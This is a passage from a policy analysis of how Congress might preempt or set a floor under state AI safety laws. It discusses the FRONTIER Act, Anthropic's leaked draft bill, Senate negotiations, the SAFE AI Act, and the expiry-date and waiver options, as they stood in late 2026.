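The bill would have protected Anthropic better in other ways. Commerce would have had to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", show Anthropic at a hearing what information it had relied on, and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials who wanted to avoid the procedure could cite a lesser danger and use export controls again.

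The bill doesn't give Washington sole power to stop a model. The rule on emergency orders binds federal officials, and Section 9 preserves general state laws. California could therefore still use its nuisance law to ask a judge to halt unsafe tests by OpenAI.

Anthropic proposed to change this in its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim explains that the draft would displace the same three state frontier laws and spare child safety laws, much like the FRONTIER Act. But it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. To suspend one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators.

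After the Fable order, a developer would understandably want a judge to decide. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to consider the harm of letting it go ahead. He thinks the draft would probably make court orders against frontier models harder to get than they are now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

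Senate negotiators were also considering a federal power over releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks between John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat). Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

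The duty of care would apply during development and the blocking power at deployment, so this plan would also cross the layers. The draft would override state AI laws too, but the negotiators had published no text when Reuters reported on it in September, so it was unclear how many of those laws it would cover. The scope matters because a Senate bill that preempted only rules on catastrophic risk would resemble the FRONTIER Act, while one that preempted all state AI laws would be closer to the 2025 moratorium.

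### A federal floor

Under a federal floor, every state rule in the table would survive unless it actually conflicted with federal law.

On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah proposed the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and give the government emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. Maloy says it would let Utah and other states adopt their own safeguards. This matters to Utah because a frontier bill there ran into trouble under federal pressure earlier in the year.

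Safety and consumer groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, had asked for something similar in September. In a letter to the Senate, more than a dozen organizations urged Congress to set a strong floor and not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government, not AI companies, to write the safety standards. This matters for a floor because states would have good reason to keep legislating if the federal minimum only made companies follow plans they had written themselves.

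Industry objects that a federal floor would bring back the patchwork of state laws. Developers would have to follow the federal rules and also check fifty states for stricter ones, so Congress would have added rules without removing any. Supporters' best reply is that state laws on frontier models have been converging. States might also see less need to pass their own laws once a serious federal law existed.

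That reply works better for reports and audits than for training. A developer can write one report that satisfies the most demanding state. But if one state required a kind of safety training that another prohibited, no single model could satisfy both. A floor would also leave in place a measure like the one Engine described, which would make some training decisions a felony, unless the measure conflicted with a federal rule. Congress could deal with this by setting a floor for disclosure and a ceiling for rules on how to train models, which is nearly the opposite of what the FRONTIER Act does.

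### One issue at a time

Bullock argues in *AI Federalism* that nobody can draw the right border between federal and state authority in advance, whatever it is based on. His main evidence is the history of electricity regulation. When electricity first reached American homes in the 1880s, companies had to generate it within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. Better technology then let companies send power much farther, courts struck down state rules on sales across state lines, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales while leaving retail sales to the states. If Congress had divided authority over electricity in 1890, it would have had to guess at all of these changes.

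He would therefore have Congress decide on a federal policy first and preempt only the state laws on the same subject. If a federal bill required transparency and protected whistleblowers, it could displace only state laws on those subjects. Congress could also choose to have no rules in some area, as it did with air fares, but it should make that choice deliberately and for a category of law it understands.

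The FRONTIER Act follows much of this advice. It imposes federal disclosure, auditing and reporting duties and bars states from imposing the same kinds of duties. It leaves whistleblower laws to the states because it has no whistleblower provisions of its own. It follows the advice less well for small developers, who would be exempt from state rules on catastrophic risk without being subject to federal ones.

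Choosing which subjects to preempt doesn't guarantee narrow preemption. Bullock discusses Dean Ball's plan to create federal transparency rules and, for three years, displace state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Colorado could lose its law on automated decisions. A state might even lose its rule that a tutor must direct suicidal pupils to a crisis line, a rule both House bills would leave alone. Bullock likes Ball's approach overall but thinks the mental health category is much too broad, and suspects that Ball meant only AI therapy.

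Going issue by issue works only if Congress acts often. Dividing authority over electricity took half a century, and by December 2026 Congress had not passed a single law on frontier developers. If it keeps failing to act, states will make most of the decisions by default, and a bad state law could do damage for years. Bullock accepts that some misguided laws would take effect, but argues that they would strengthen the case for preempting them, as Colorado's first AI act did before it came into force. Colorado has since replaced that act, so a state can also correct its own mistake. But neither kind of correction would help a developer much if it had already changed its model to obey a bad law.

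### Federal rules, state lawsuits

Congress could also write a single set of rules and let the states help enforce it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sign up to receive developers' incident reports and then sue over violations of the federal transparency rules. They could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day and court orders requiring compliance. If A ignored its own safety framework, California could sue much as it can under SB 53, but the state would no longer decide what the framework had to contain.

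This would help if federal officials lost interest in enforcing the law, which is one of Bullock's worries about the Commerce Department. It would also give states something in return for the power they lose, as the nutrition labeling law did.

The weak point is that Washington could still take over a case. If the US attorney general sued first, states could not sue the same company over the same violations. If a state sued first, its case would stop once the federal government sued, and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the company could therefore sue, settle cheaply and possibly end the state's case. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states object to a federal settlement.

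States also can't enforce a standard until it has been written. The bill tells the under secretary of commerce to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and if those were vague, state attorneys general would have little to enforce. States couldn't enforce the emergency orders either, since the bill gives that job to the US attorney general alone.

### Expiry dates and waivers

Congress could make a ban on state law temporary, as in the June draft. Bullock, writing in November 2025, thinks even three years may be too long, because three years earlier the public had never used ChatGPT. He suggests a two-year ban on a narrow category of state law.

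An expiry date makes Congress look at the question again, and it limits the damage if Congress drew the line badly. Developers dislike the uncertainty, since a model that takes a year to plan and train could be released under different rules from those in force when work began. Temporary bans also tend to last. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year ban on state taxes on internet access, then extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

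Congress could also let only the ban on state law expire. Federal duties would then continue as a floor, and companies that wanted to keep a single standard would have to persuade Congress to renew the ban. If the federal duties expired on the same day as the ban, frontier developers would briefly be bound only by whatever state laws were still on the books.

A waiver lets one state go further while the ban stays in place for the others. California regulated car emissions this way for decades. Frazier's draft bill would grant a waiver to a state whose policy didn't affect the rest of the country. California might get permission to require extra reporting on incidents within the state, but probably not to regulate training data. But the federal government has to approve the waiver and can later revoke it, as it did to California in 2025. The FRONTIER Act has neither a waiver nor an expiry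 date.

### After the elections

None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate talks had stalled before the elections. Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee would not act before election day. Cruz said any session to amend and vote on the bill would have to come in the "lame duck", the weeks before the new Congress, after which Republicans will no longer run his committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's lead Democrat, had already raised concerns about the talks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, describes her concerns as part of a dispute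 over how far the bill should go. Cantwell would normally be next in line for the chair, so her objections will carry more weight.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors had published only an outline, and Beyer said they were still consulting experts on the text. But a floor suits the new majority better than it suited the old one. House Democrats were already wary of preemption, and in June their commission on AI said the Great American AI Act draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

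President Trump can veto any bill, and a pure floor would include none of the preemption that the White House requested in March. The FRONTIER Act would give him a uniform standard for catastrophic risk and give Democrats audits, emergency powers and a role for state attorneys general. It may therefore be easier to enact than a pure floor, especially if Democrats can restore the expiry date.
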